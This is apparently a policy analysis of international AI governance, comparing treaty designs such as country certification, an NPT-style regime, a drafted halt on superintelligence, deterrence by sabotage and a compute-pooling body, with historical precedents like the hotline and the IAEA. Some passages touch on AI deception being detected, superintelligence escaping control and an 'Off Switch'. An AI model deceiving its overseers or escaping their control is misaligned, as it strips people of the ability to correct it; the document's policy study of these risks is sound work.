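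The number of powers may not keep rising. RAND has modelled competing blocs by how advanced their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware and capital they have. Under some conditions the blocs converge, and under others the gap between them grows irreversibly. An irreversible gap would leave fewer parties to satisfy, but the weaker bloc would have less to bargain with.

Openly released models increase the number of actors without increasing the number of frontier developers. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. On 13 June 2026, the day after Washington restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model that any business can download and run. According to Lawfare, Z.ai marketed the model on the promise of borderless access. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe*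 (2026) reports that by August several Chinese open models were competing near the technological frontier. An American order, or even an agreement between a few Western governments, can do little about such models.

Controls on spread also fail when some states stay out. The Atlantic Council gives the example of spyware, which dozens of countries brought under an existing export-control arrangement in 2013. Some states never joined and others enforced the rules loosely, so vendors moved.

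### How controls on spread wear out

In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, written for RAND, Sytsma (2026) models why controls can weaken even if nobody changes them. Each actor compares what a dangerous capability is worth to it with the cost of getting it. Once a developer has demonstrated the capability, that cost tends to fall as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more actors find it worth acquiring. The control regime will tolerate access by only some of them. As the gap between demand and tolerated access widens, the burden of enforcement grows, and controls fail when it exceeds what the regime can sustain.

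Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 actors want the capability in the first year, and that this number doubles every year as the cost of acquiring the capability halves. The regime tolerates 5 of them and polices the rest. If policing each actor takes 1 unit of resources and the regime has 50 units a year, the units it needs rise from 5 to 15, 35 and then 75, and it fails in the fourth year. An export control that doubled that cost would delay failure by a year, as would halving the resources needed to police each actor. Doing both would delay it by two years.

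Sytsma doesn't treat failure as inevitable, because it requires several conditions to hold at once and policy can influence most of them. The window lasts longer if the cost of enforcement grows slowly as the number of actors rises, which favours watching a few chip factories over thousands of users. But export controls and similar tools may still only delay failure. Cold War controls similarly delayed adversaries' acquisition of technology without preventing it, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

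Sytsma would use that time to control the other things people need to turn an AI capability into harm. Someone with a model's instructions for making a virus still needs materials and equipment, which may remain scarce after the model is widely available. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise recommends using the delay from compute controls to prepare society for the spread of advanced AI. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose AI nonproliferation but want many of the same defences, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They think controls can delay the spread of AI by a few months at most, so they would make the defences the urgent priority. These defences need international rules too, because an attacker can order from whichever country screens least.

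Withholding a model also delays the people who could use it for defence. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares controlled access with open release. Under controlled access, the model multiplies the harm that a strategic adversary could do with the capability by

*F* = *λ* / (*λ* + *ρ*)

Here *λ* is the rate at which the adversary catches up and *ρ* is the rate at which the model discounts later harm. If *ρ* is 10 per cent a year and the adversary needs ten years on average, *F* is 0.5, so withholding halves the harm. If the adversary needs three months, *F* is about 0.98, so withholding prevents only about 2 per cent of the harm, while defenders still have to wait. Controlled access is therefore better when the adversary is slow, but open release can become better as the adversary gets faster. This switch comes earlier when defenders can use the model more productively.

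If open release also helped enough opportunistic criminals, controlled access could remain better than open release however quickly the main adversary caught up. This depends on how much harm attackers can do with a given amount of capability compared with how much defenders can prevent with it, which probably differs between hacking and biology.

### Countries without frontier AI

Most countries won't be among the AI powers, however many there are. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that technological dependence may overtake security as Washington's greatest leverage over Europe. In *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, a RAND study, Giambertoni (2026) uses four scenarios to assess when American partnerships with the EU and its members would be most valuable. The scenarios differ in whether general-purpose or specialised AI makes more money, and in how open the most advanced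 models are. Giambertoni focuses on American interests, but the same scenarios imply different options for Europe.

| Where the value is | Advanced models mostly closed | Advanced models mostly open |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | Bargain for access, using assets such as chip-making machines | Build enough computing power to run the models at home |
| Specialised AI | Offer industrial data and expertise in return for access | Adapt open models to European industries |

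Two kinds of cooperation look worthwhile to Giambertoni in all four scenarios: making tests, evaluations and standards compatible across the Atlantic, and protecting the supply of the Dutch company ASML's lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. Giambertoni considers the controls on ASML's sales to China necessary, but notes that the lost revenue puts pressure on research that American AI hardware also depends on. Three further efforts should depend on how two indicators develop: the benchmark gap between open and closed models, and the difference in profit margins between general-purpose and specialised providers.

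An option that works for Washington in every scenario may still leave Europe exposed. Common tests would help European companies sell AI in America, but they wouldn't have kept Fable 5 running in June. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara, 2026) lists unpredictable US policy and Europe's differing positions on China among the main barriers to working together. CFG's *AI Preparedness* looks, from Europe's perspective, for options that work in all five of its futures, from "Plateau" to "Take-off". Open models and a real share of the benefits matter more for countries with neither ASML nor a large market, which have less leverage than Europe.

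### Easy alignment, hard alignment and misuse

How much restraint governments need depends on how long safety research will take compared with building dangerous systems. If dangerous systems are one year away and a reliable alignment method is three years away, someone has to delay those systems by two years. If the method will be ready before the systems are, developers need only the method and a reason to use it.

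When **alignment is easy**, sharing methods and setting standards may be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor lean towards this view. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to improve both deception and its detection. Testers can examine a system's internals, and banks, regulators and other institutions provide further protection. Some enforcement would still help, because a developer that skips an expensive safety step gains an advantage over those that don't.

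When **alignment is hard**, shared safety methods aren't good enough yet, so institutions have to limit what developers build while research continues. Barnett explains that the limit has to come before training because, once a dangerous model exists, its owner can't prove to a rival that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Monitoring and verifying large training runs therefore becomes much more valuable, whether the limit is a slower pace or a complete halt. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, hard alignment also makes racing worse for both rivals. This can give them a reason to accept limits, but only if both governments believe the evidence that alignment is hard.

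If the main danger is **misuse**, where the AI does what a harmful user wants, governments need to share information about threats and respond quickly. Limits on states do little to stop a criminal who already has a capable model. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that software that finds security flaws far faster than people can has been freely available for years, and that defenders have made good use of it. They admit that earlier changes were painful. When computer worms were new, teenagers could bring down major websites. Schools, hospitals and power grids could be in a similar position now, so a country with good defences could help others by sharing tools and warnings.

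These remedies can conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that open models would make society more resilient if AI is normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could resolve the uncertainty. They don't want governments to restrict people's freedom because of such an uncertain risk. Barnett is similarly uncertain but concludes that governments should preserve the option of restraint while they still have it. Joint assessment of AI is especially valuable here, because evidence about how hard alignment is would change what both sides recommend.

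Easy alignment would not remove the need for a hotline, because a perfectly obedient system could still frighten a rival. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that people can keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI only if relations between competing powers are stable enough to let them build the necessary institutions.

The table compares each condition with a future in which progress is slow, two powers lead and alignment is easy. The entries are based on arguments in the literature and inferences from them, not on measurements.

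| Function | Fast progress | Many powers or open models | Hard alignment | Mostly misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Quick assessment gains value; long joint projects lose it | Shifts towards defences | Rises, if limits leave time for it | Shifts towards defences |
| Standard-setting | Falls, unless a small group can revise rules quickly | Rises, but agreement is harder | Not enough alone | Rises for suppliers of dangerous materials |
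| Monitoring | Rises | Rises, at greater cost | Rises | Shifts towards attacks and attempted misuse |
| Verification | Rises, but methods wear out sooner | Harder as sites multiply | Rises most | Does little against private attackers |
| Crisis communication | Rises | Rises, and needs more members | Rises | Rises |
| Enforcement | Shifts towards delegated emergency powers | Shifts towards scarce inputs | Rises | Shifts towards criminals and suppliers |
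| Sharing of benefits | Harder to arrange in time | Access to models is a weaker inducement | Rises as payment for restraint | Rises for defensive tools |

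## Would an agreement to limit AI development work in more than one future?

Most plans for limiting AI development suit one kind of world politics. Some work only if the leading powers share a fear of AI, while others require only that they fear each other. Five designs cover most of the range, from trade rules that leave development legal to a halt that could last for decades. None of them would work unchanged in all three futures: a hostile race, a managed rivalry (where rivals compete but accept some common rules) and broad cooperation. A verified halt would restrain AI the most, but it requires both the US and Chinese governments to change their minds about the technology. Deterrence by sabotage requires almost no agreement, but it could start a war.

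### Certifying countries and closing markets to the rest

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. To qualify, a country would need laws that meet an agreed minimum and a regulator able to enforce them. In one version, the country would have to license training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the companies conducting them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Members would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

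National regulators would inspect their own companies, so frontier developers wouldn't have to admit foreign inspectors. A country with too few experts could ask the organisation to inspect on its behalf.

Punishing a country that breaks a treaty often takes political effort, and each member hopes another will make it. The design also addresses this problem by requiring countries to write the trade bans into their own law before they could be certified. Punishment would then follow by default, and members would have to act to prevent it. Trager and colleagues cite research in which treaties tied to trade were much more likely than others to achieve their aims.

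The certification scheme suits a future of broad cooperation, because governments first have to agree on minimum standards. It covers only civilian AI, since Trager and colleagues expect military arms control to be slower and harder. In a hostile race, a government could move its riskiest projects to its military, where certification wouldn't apply.

Defection by a leading country is a more general problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country loses 10 points if it follows the rules, and 20 points multiplied by the members' share of the world market if it is excluded. If members hold 80 per cent of the market, the country would lose 16 points by being excluded, so it complies. If a member with 35 per cent then leaves, the loss from exclusion falls to 9 points and the others do better to leave as well. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the exit of one key market might lead other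 members to leave in this way. They suggest that the regime might survive in a weaker form, in which each member decides for itself whether to ban trade.

A managed rivalry would most likely produce two groups of countries, each certifying its own members. That would preserve some safety rules within each group but would not limit the race between them. Open models would also complicate an agreement in any future, because a company can download one from an uncertified country without going through customs.

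### Keeping advanced AI in a few hands

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, examine a design they call NPT+, named after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few great powers would keep developing advanced AI and stop it from spreading to anyone else. They would agree on norms for using it and compensate the excluded countries with a share of the benefits, such as access to models over the internet without the weights.

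NPT+ suits a managed rivalry. The great powers wouldn't have to admit inspectors to their laboratories, and might disclose only things like their military doctrines. They would also have less reason to cheat than under a limit on their own development, since one more small country with advanced AI changes the balance of power less than a rival's secret breakthrough. A version of NPT+ can begin even in a hostile race, because a state that controls an essential input, such as chip-design software, can restrict exports without anyone else's consent.

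Historical evidence supports this approach more than it supports limits on the great powers themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers agreeing to verifiable limits on developing a powerful military technology that they had no substitute for. States banned biological weapons without inspections, but the major powers already had nuclear weapons, which were more useful. The United States accepted a treaty limiting missile defences when they barely worked, then withdrew once they began to look viable.

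However, restricting AI to a few actors doesn't make those actors careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the design works best if the danger levels off as the technology improves. This happened with nuclear weapons. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and retaliate, extra warheads were of little use, and the two countries could agree to limit them.

Suppose each power developing advanced AI has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, independently of the others. If researchers end the danger after five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 64 per cent with ten powers and 18 per cent with two. If the danger lasts twenty years, the chance is 55 per cent even with two powers.

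The great powers might also fail to keep the technology to themselves. They have reasons to arm their allies, and their companies want customers. China would be an essential member, yet Chinese companies already publish the weights of models close to the frontier. Broad cooperation brings a different problem, because keeping others out is harder to justify when the world looks less threatening. After the Cold War, for example, Western governments replaced their strict controls on exports to communist countries with a weaker arrangement.

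The defence scholars Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. This is a fair warning to anyone who expects controls on AI to hold as well as controls on uranium. But rules for AI in hospitals or banks wouldn't stop a hostile government from acquiring a model that designs weapons, so they can't replace non-proliferation where that is the main danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who don't claim that NPT+ is enough, think it is too soon to tell whether non-proliferation, verified limits or a single international monopoly is most feasible for AI.

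### A halt before superintelligence

MIRI's researchers want to stop the race altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides a full draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and could use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Owners could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

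Anyone with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility, because larger clusters can reach the banned level much faster. Sixteen H100s would take about two years of continuous work to reach it, whereas 100,000 would take less than three hours.

A cap on computing power wouldn't be enough by itself, because algorithms keep improving. Even at the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume, an unmonitored training run could match what the largest permitted run can do today in a little over four years. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. The researchers admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a ban is enforceable, partly because few people do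 this work. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

**Enforcement** would depend on an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only when both agree. Inspectors could enter a suspicious site within 24 hours of the Council's decision, up to 20 times a year in each country. But either power could veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for the veto by giving both powers all the information the treaty's technical body collects, so that their own intelligence agencies can assess it.

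If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, any party with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes. These would be a last resort, normally after sanctions had failed, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review each action afterwards, but since it acts by consensus, it probably couldn't condemn the United States or China. Scher and colleagues describe this deterrence as core to the agreement. The halt therefore depends on much the same threat as deterrence by sabotage, but the agreement adds procedures that make a mistake less likely. An accused country would have to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. An attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop.

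The procedures are weakest when a leading power decides to leave. It would have to give a year's notice, then surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government that thinks its survival is at stake seems unlikely to comply. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger measures that the draft leaves out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. Those would make leaving much harder, but governments would also be less willing to sign.

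So the draft treaty suits a future in which both governments believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including the people who built it. That belief is also the best answer to the historical objection from Emery-Xu and colleagues. A government that holds it wouldn't think it was giving up a useful weapon, because it would expect nobody to be able to use superintelligence as one. In terms of the earlier games, it would value racing alone less than mutual restraint. But a government that expects to control superintelligence sees the treaty as a demand to give up the greatest military advantage in history. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist yet.

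A partial pause would gain only limited time. In late 2025, they estimated that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US-China pause without worldwide enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years. In a managed rivalry, the United States and China might prefer to constrain frontier development without stopping it. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can do this in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

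The halt would also sacrifice large benefits. Scher and colleagues would allow existing models and encourage specialised AI for uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. But training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the limit, so nobody could build a general successor on the same scale. Suppose each year of delay does 1 point of harm and extinction would do 1,000. A twenty-year halt is then worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than two percentage points. It could easily do so if the chance is 10 per cent, the figure Scher and colleagues use to make their case. If the chance is 1 per cent, even eliminating it wouldn't justify the halt.

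They would lift the restrictions once conditions such as a reliable record of solving alignment problems had been met, but they want governments to prepare for a halt of decades. Even friendly countries would find it hard to sustain a halt for that long, because people would notice the benefits they were missing, such as better medical care, without seeing the disaster they had avoided.

### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

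A state can also restrain a rival without the rival's consent. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that if one great power were building AI that could dominate another, the second would spy on the project and threaten to disrupt it. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

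A state carrying out these threats might start with cyberattacks and disruption of the chip supply, move on to physical sabotage and, in the worst case, fire missiles at data centres and their power plants. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect an informal version of this system of threats to arise by itself, because AI projects are hard to defend. They want governments to make it more stable by telling each other what would provoke an attack and by deliberately leaving important AI facilities open to disruption.

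This design suits a hostile race because it works between governments that don't trust each other at all. But AI improves in small steps, and no single training run is clearly a bid for domination, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Suppose a state would lose 80 points if its rival came to dominate it, and 20 points from retaliation if it struck first. Striking is then worthwhile if the chance of domination is above 25 per cent. If the true chance is 15 per cent but a nervous intelligence agency puts it at 30, the state will strike even though the true risk doesn't justify it.

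Agreeing on **red lines** in advance would reduce such mistakes. For example, two governments might agree to treat an undeclared data centre above a certain size as a threat. But a precise line shows a rival how far it can safely go, so governments may prefer to stay vague. The line would also need revising whenever better algorithms let a smaller data centre do the same work.

The objection about escalation is harder to answer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a preventive war especially plausible if a state can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. Advocates of MAIM can reply that this danger exists whether or not anyone names it, and that a known series of escalating responses is safer than improvisation. That is reasonable, but a public doctrine of sabotage could also encourage attacks that governments would otherwise consider too extreme.

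Iran's nuclear programme, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for Protective Actions, is some evidence of what sabotage can achieve. In 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. This may have delayed the programme, but it survived, and in June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, whereas the United States and China both have them. And since model weights are easy to copy, destroying a data centre may not destroy the AI trained there.

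As Barnett and Scher point out, states can probably watch and disrupt each other's projects as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. A managed rivalry would help, because a state could use an incident channel to explain a suspicious project before its rival attacked. In broad cooperation, the threat of attack would still deter a secret project, but each partner would have to accept that the others could always attack it.

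### An international body that controls compute

A 2026 proposal combines sabotage with central control. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power into a few secure facilities and coordinate AI development there. Each member state would keep the means to monitor the organisation and to stop dangerous work by the organisation or another state. The organisation might begin with streamlined decision-making like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled heavy industry after the Second World War.

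The case for giving an international body control of the chips is that equal AI capabilities wouldn't end the competition. Even if two countries had identical models, the one that let AI run more of its factories and laboratories would grow faster, and it could later use those factories to make weapons. Inspections of training runs would miss this because they check how a model was made, not how people use it. A body that controlled the chips could monitor both training and use.

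It would also be dangerous, because whoever captured it would gain control of most of the world's advanced AI at once. The proposal would give many states the power to shut it down, but it is difficult to decide how many should have to agree. Suppose there are 30 members and each has a 1 per cent chance every year of stopping the facilities by mistake or for its own advantage. If any one of them can do so alone, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 26 per cent a year. If 20 of them have to agree, that risk almost disappears, but 11 states could then keep a captured organisation running by refusing. Under the proposal, states would try a collective shutdown first, and single states would intervene only in extreme cases. Even so, a government whose hospitals and army ran on the organisation's AI might hesitate to do either.

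Scher and colleagues face a milder version of this objection, because their treaty would track chips and researchers in ways that a repressive government could abuse. They reply that the present course is worse, since it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That reply is persuasive for a treaty that stops superintelligence from being built, but weaker for a body that would go on developing advanced AI, because power would still be concentrated.

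Broad cooperation is the only future in which the leading powers would willingly hand over their chips. Under the proposal, other countries, such as France and the UK, could start a coalition and press the leaders by announcing in advance the thresholds at which they would act to stop AI development. Those thresholds would be deliberately somewhat ambiguous, which brings back the problem of unclear red lines. In a hostile race, Washington or Beijing might treat the announcement as a threat of attack and defend its data centres instead of surrendering them.

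### The slowdown that companies proposed in September 2026

Companies can also hold back without a treaty. In September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publicly supported slowing development. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) collects experts' assessments of their commitments.

Four days after the Atlantic Council's assessment appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety.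 OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

Neither the United States nor China turned the idea into a rule, and the September summit set no limit on frontier AI. Trump and Bessent both wanted to preserve the American lead, which is hard to reconcile with asking American companies to slow down.

The episode is evidence that some competitors would rather not race at full speed. They may not be in a strict prisoner's dilemma, although even companies in such a dilemma could want a rule that bound everyone. But companies give up little by voicing public support, and each would need to know that the others were really holding back. The audits of computing power that Dean and Larsen propose might show this if the promised cut were large.

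A slowdown by American companies alone would also leave the international problem unsolved. If it lasted long enough for Chinese companies to catch up, Washington would have a strong reason to end it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would expect visible restraint to calm Beijing and make a Chinese slowdown more likely. But Chinese officials would first have to believe that the American companies weren't continuing in secret, perhaps for the Pentagon, and they would have little reason to believe that without a treaty or an audit they accepted.

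### Moving from one future to another

A design that fails in a hostile race could still become useful if the race ended. Barnett and Scher, researchers at MIRI, favour a halt but know governments won't accept one today, so they separate building an "Off Switch" from using it. The switch is the combination of technology, laws and institutions that would let the world stop dangerous AI development on demand. They argue that even people who doubt that AI will escape control might want one, because the same powers would help against terrorists and in other emergencies.

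Each of Barnett and Scher's other trajectories could also lead to an agreement to limit AI development, in a different way. Governments that regulate lightly today could choose either a national project or an Off Switch once they step in. A US national project might stop if its own staff found the work too dangerous, but only if it had decided beforehand what evidence would make it stop. Under a threat of sabotage, both sides already watch each other and accept slower progress. They could turn this into a treaty if they could credibly promise to share AI's benefits or not to attack each other. Barnett and Scher present much of this as research questions and don't estimate how likely any of these moves is.

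Scher and colleagues offer one possible path as an illustration, not a recommendation. The American and Chinese leaders would first make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems every year, and warn each other before very large training runs. Next, they would negotiate the limits while testing ways to verify how chips are used. The full halt would begin only after that, giving researchers time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.

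The September dialogue and incident channel resemble parts of the first two stages, but this is weak evidence that the two governments are moving toward the later ones. A state gives up little by giving warning of a training run, and the warning may protect it from a misunderstanding, whereas a ban on that run takes away something it wants. Governments could complete the early stages and never go further.

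The negotiations might also take too long. Moving in slow stages builds trust, but the halt has to begin before anyone trains a dangerous model. A crisis could speed up the negotiations or convince each side that it has to win.

Some early steps would be useful for several designs. A reliable record of where advanced chips are would help to enforce export controls, verify a halt or set up a body that controls compute. But it would also give a saboteur a list of targets, so rivals would have to agree on how much of the record to share before they had agreed on its purpose.

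The table gives the assumption that decides whether each design would work in each future. The entries are judgements based on the arguments above.

| Design | Hostile race | Managed rivalry | Broad cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification backed by trade measures | Access to members' markets is worth more than an unregulated lead | Each bloc certifies its own members honestly | The largest markets stay in |
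| Non-proliferation with norms of use | One power controls inputs that others can't replace | Both powers stop their companies from spreading the technology | Excluded countries receive enough of the benefits |
| MIRI's halt agreement | Both governments come to fear superintelligence more than each other | Each power can detect secret training in time to stop it | Members accept the lost benefits for as long as alignment takes |
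| Deterrence by sabotage | A state can stop a rival's project without starting a war | Both sides agree on what would justify an attack | Partners tolerate being open to attack |
| Compute-control body with shared deterrence | Outside pressure makes the leading powers give up their chips | Neither leading power can capture the body | Members can stop the body without often doing so by mistake |
| Slowdown by companies | Companies hold back even if foreign rivals don't | Audits convince the other government | Governments turn the promises into law |

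## Have past institutions survived changes in rivalry?

History offers the closest test of whether institutions survive changes in rivalry, since nobody can put the same institution through a hostile race, a managed rivalry and broad cooperation and compare the results. Washington and Moscow built several institutions in one political climate and had to use them in another. Of the eight cases in the table, four lasted or finished their work, three ended or lost their main members, and one never got started.

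| Case | Function | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | International control of dangerous nuclear work | Wartime allies became rivals | Talks failed within months |
| IAEA, 1957 | Promoting and inspecting civilian nuclear energy | Tension rose and fell, then Russia invaded Ukraine | It gained members and powers |
| Smallpox eradication, 1958–1980 | Joint vaccination campaign | Tension rose and fell | It reached its goal |
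| Hotline, 1963 | Crisis communication | Tension rose and fell, then Russia invaded Ukraine | It continues on newer equipment |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea | Détente collapsed after 1979 | Reviews continued, with gaps, until at least 2021 |
| INF Treaty, 1987–2019 | Ban on medium-range land-based missiles | Relations soured, and China built such missiles | The United States withdrew |
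| Open Skies Treaty, signed 1992 | Unarmed observation flights | Relations soured | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
| New START, 2011–2026 | Limits on long-range nuclear weapons | Russia invaded Ukraine, and China's arsenal grew | It expired |

### The hotline and the naval agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, it linked teleprinters rather than telephones. Written messages gave leaders time to read carefully and avoided hurried translation. Operators tested the link every day. During the Six-Day War of 1967, the two sides used it almost two dozen times, partly to explain American fleet movements that Moscow might have seen as a threat. According to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day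 War* (Simon and Simon, 2017), the Soviet leadership used it much more broadly than the two sides had intended in 1963.

The recent record is more mixed. In November 2024, the Kremlin's spokesman told the Russian state agency TASS that the original link was no longer active, and that the presidents had a newer secure channel with video but hadn't used it recently. Lower-level officials were in more frequent contact. In autumn 2022, when Russia was threatening to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, AFP quoted the US national security adviser as saying that senior officials had exchanged messages frequently. After President Biden left office, the Kremlin's spokesman told TASS that the hotline remained in place. Direct communication between the two governments has therefore outlasted the original equipment, though a line can go unused for years when the presidents don't want to talk.

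The Incidents at Sea Agreement commits the US and Soviet navies to avoid collisions, aggressive manoeuvres and interference with each other's exercises. Officers meet each year to review complaints. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes the agreement's hardest early test, which came after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In April 1980, the US Navy complained of six Soviet violations in eight days around a single American ship, and the Pentagon considered postponing the annual review due in Moscow that May. A legal adviser objected that postponement might let the Soviets claim that the Americans had breached the agreement and that it needed renegotiating. He also pointed out that the review existed to deal with such complaints.

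The Americans attended the meeting but skipped the lavish social programme. Their hosts kept reminding them that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The meetings continued under President Reagan, and in 1983 his navy secretary said that some kinds of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them at the meetings. The Americans, in turn, had changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

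A fixed date for the review seems to have helped, because someone had to cancel it and take the blame if it didn't happen. The two navies also had their own reasons to avoid collisions, whatever their governments thought of each other. The US-China incident channel for AI could copy both features with little effort by having technical staff run a yearly review.

The meetings continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, even though the US Navy had cut its regular contacts with Russia (Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016)). Officers met again in Moscow in May 2021 (McCurdy's *U.S., Russia meet to discuss intercepts at air and sea* (2021)). There seem to be no public reports of a meeting since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The agreement has never guaranteed good behaviour. The U.S. Naval Institute notes unsafe low passes by Russian aircraft over American warships and gaps of several years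 between reviews.

### The IAEA and smallpox

According to the Wilson Center, the Americans and Soviets at times got on strikingly well in the negotiations that created the IAEA. The sharper division was between countries that had nuclear technology and countries that wanted it. The agency started slowly, hiring its first inspector two years after its founding and carrying out its first inspection in 1962 (Davenport 2022, reviewing Elisabeth Roehrlich's history *Inspectors for Peace*). The Cuban missile crisis strengthened the superpowers' shared wish to keep other countries from getting the bomb. They worked together on inspection rules in the 1960s and 1970s, sometimes against their own allies. For example, the United States opposed some European governments that wanted to inspect themselves because they feared industrial espionage.

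The agency placed few demands on the superpowers, since its inspectors mostly visited other countries. It also offered those countries technical assistance, which historians in Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues (2024), *Roundtable Review 15-24*, describe as its selling point. Its image as a purely technical body allowed scientists from both blocs to work together.

The compromises that kept states in the IAEA also left its inspectors weak. Iraq, North Korea and Iran all exploited gaps in the rules, and Davenport points out that the stronger inspections states negotiated in 1997 are still voluntary. When inspectors travelled to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in 2022, they needed the consent of the Russian forces occupying it. The IAEA could still do useful work during a war between two of its members, but only work that both sides allowed.

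In 1953, the head of the World Health Organization proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide, but little came of it until 1958. That year, Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, won broad support for the idea at the World Health Assembly. The Soviet Union also donated vaccine (*The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication*). For years the campaign had only about $100,000 a year, according to the history magazine Origins, and a larger programme later passed by just two votes. The historian Manela writes that the United States then provided much of the money and the Soviet Union most of the vaccine. The disease was gone by 1977.

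CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* attributes the campaign's success to the World Health Organization, the superpowers' interest in eradicating the disease, and the independence of the health experts. Trust played little part. The Russian virologist Sandakhchiev recalls in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks* that each side suspected the other of wanting to turn smallpox research into weapons. They could still cooperate because vaccinating villages revealed nothing about military laboratories. Anyone could also see whether the disease had disappeared, whereas nobody has an equally clear test of whether an AI system is safe.

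### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear activities. The talks had failed by the end of the year. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) identifies several obstacles, the most instructive of which is the order of the steps. The plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, after which the United States could have abandoned it and kept both the information and its bombs. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that Washington was asking Moscow "to reveal her only two cards immediately", meaning American ignorance of Soviet research and of Soviet uranium supplies.

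Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, also insisted that no country should be able to veto punishments for cheating. Critics replied that the veto hardly mattered, because if a major power broke the treaty, the others would be free to act anyway. Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he could not easily back down.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that only radically different circumstances could have saved the Baruch Plan, so a better negotiator probably wouldn't have. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors, while many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. Both governments thought they would do better without a deal. The plan's failure is therefore evidence about *p*, the chance that states create an institution at all, but only weak evidence about how long one would last. MAGIC and the proposed body to control compute would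 face the same problem with the order of steps, since the first country to hand over its chips would be exposed until its rival followed.

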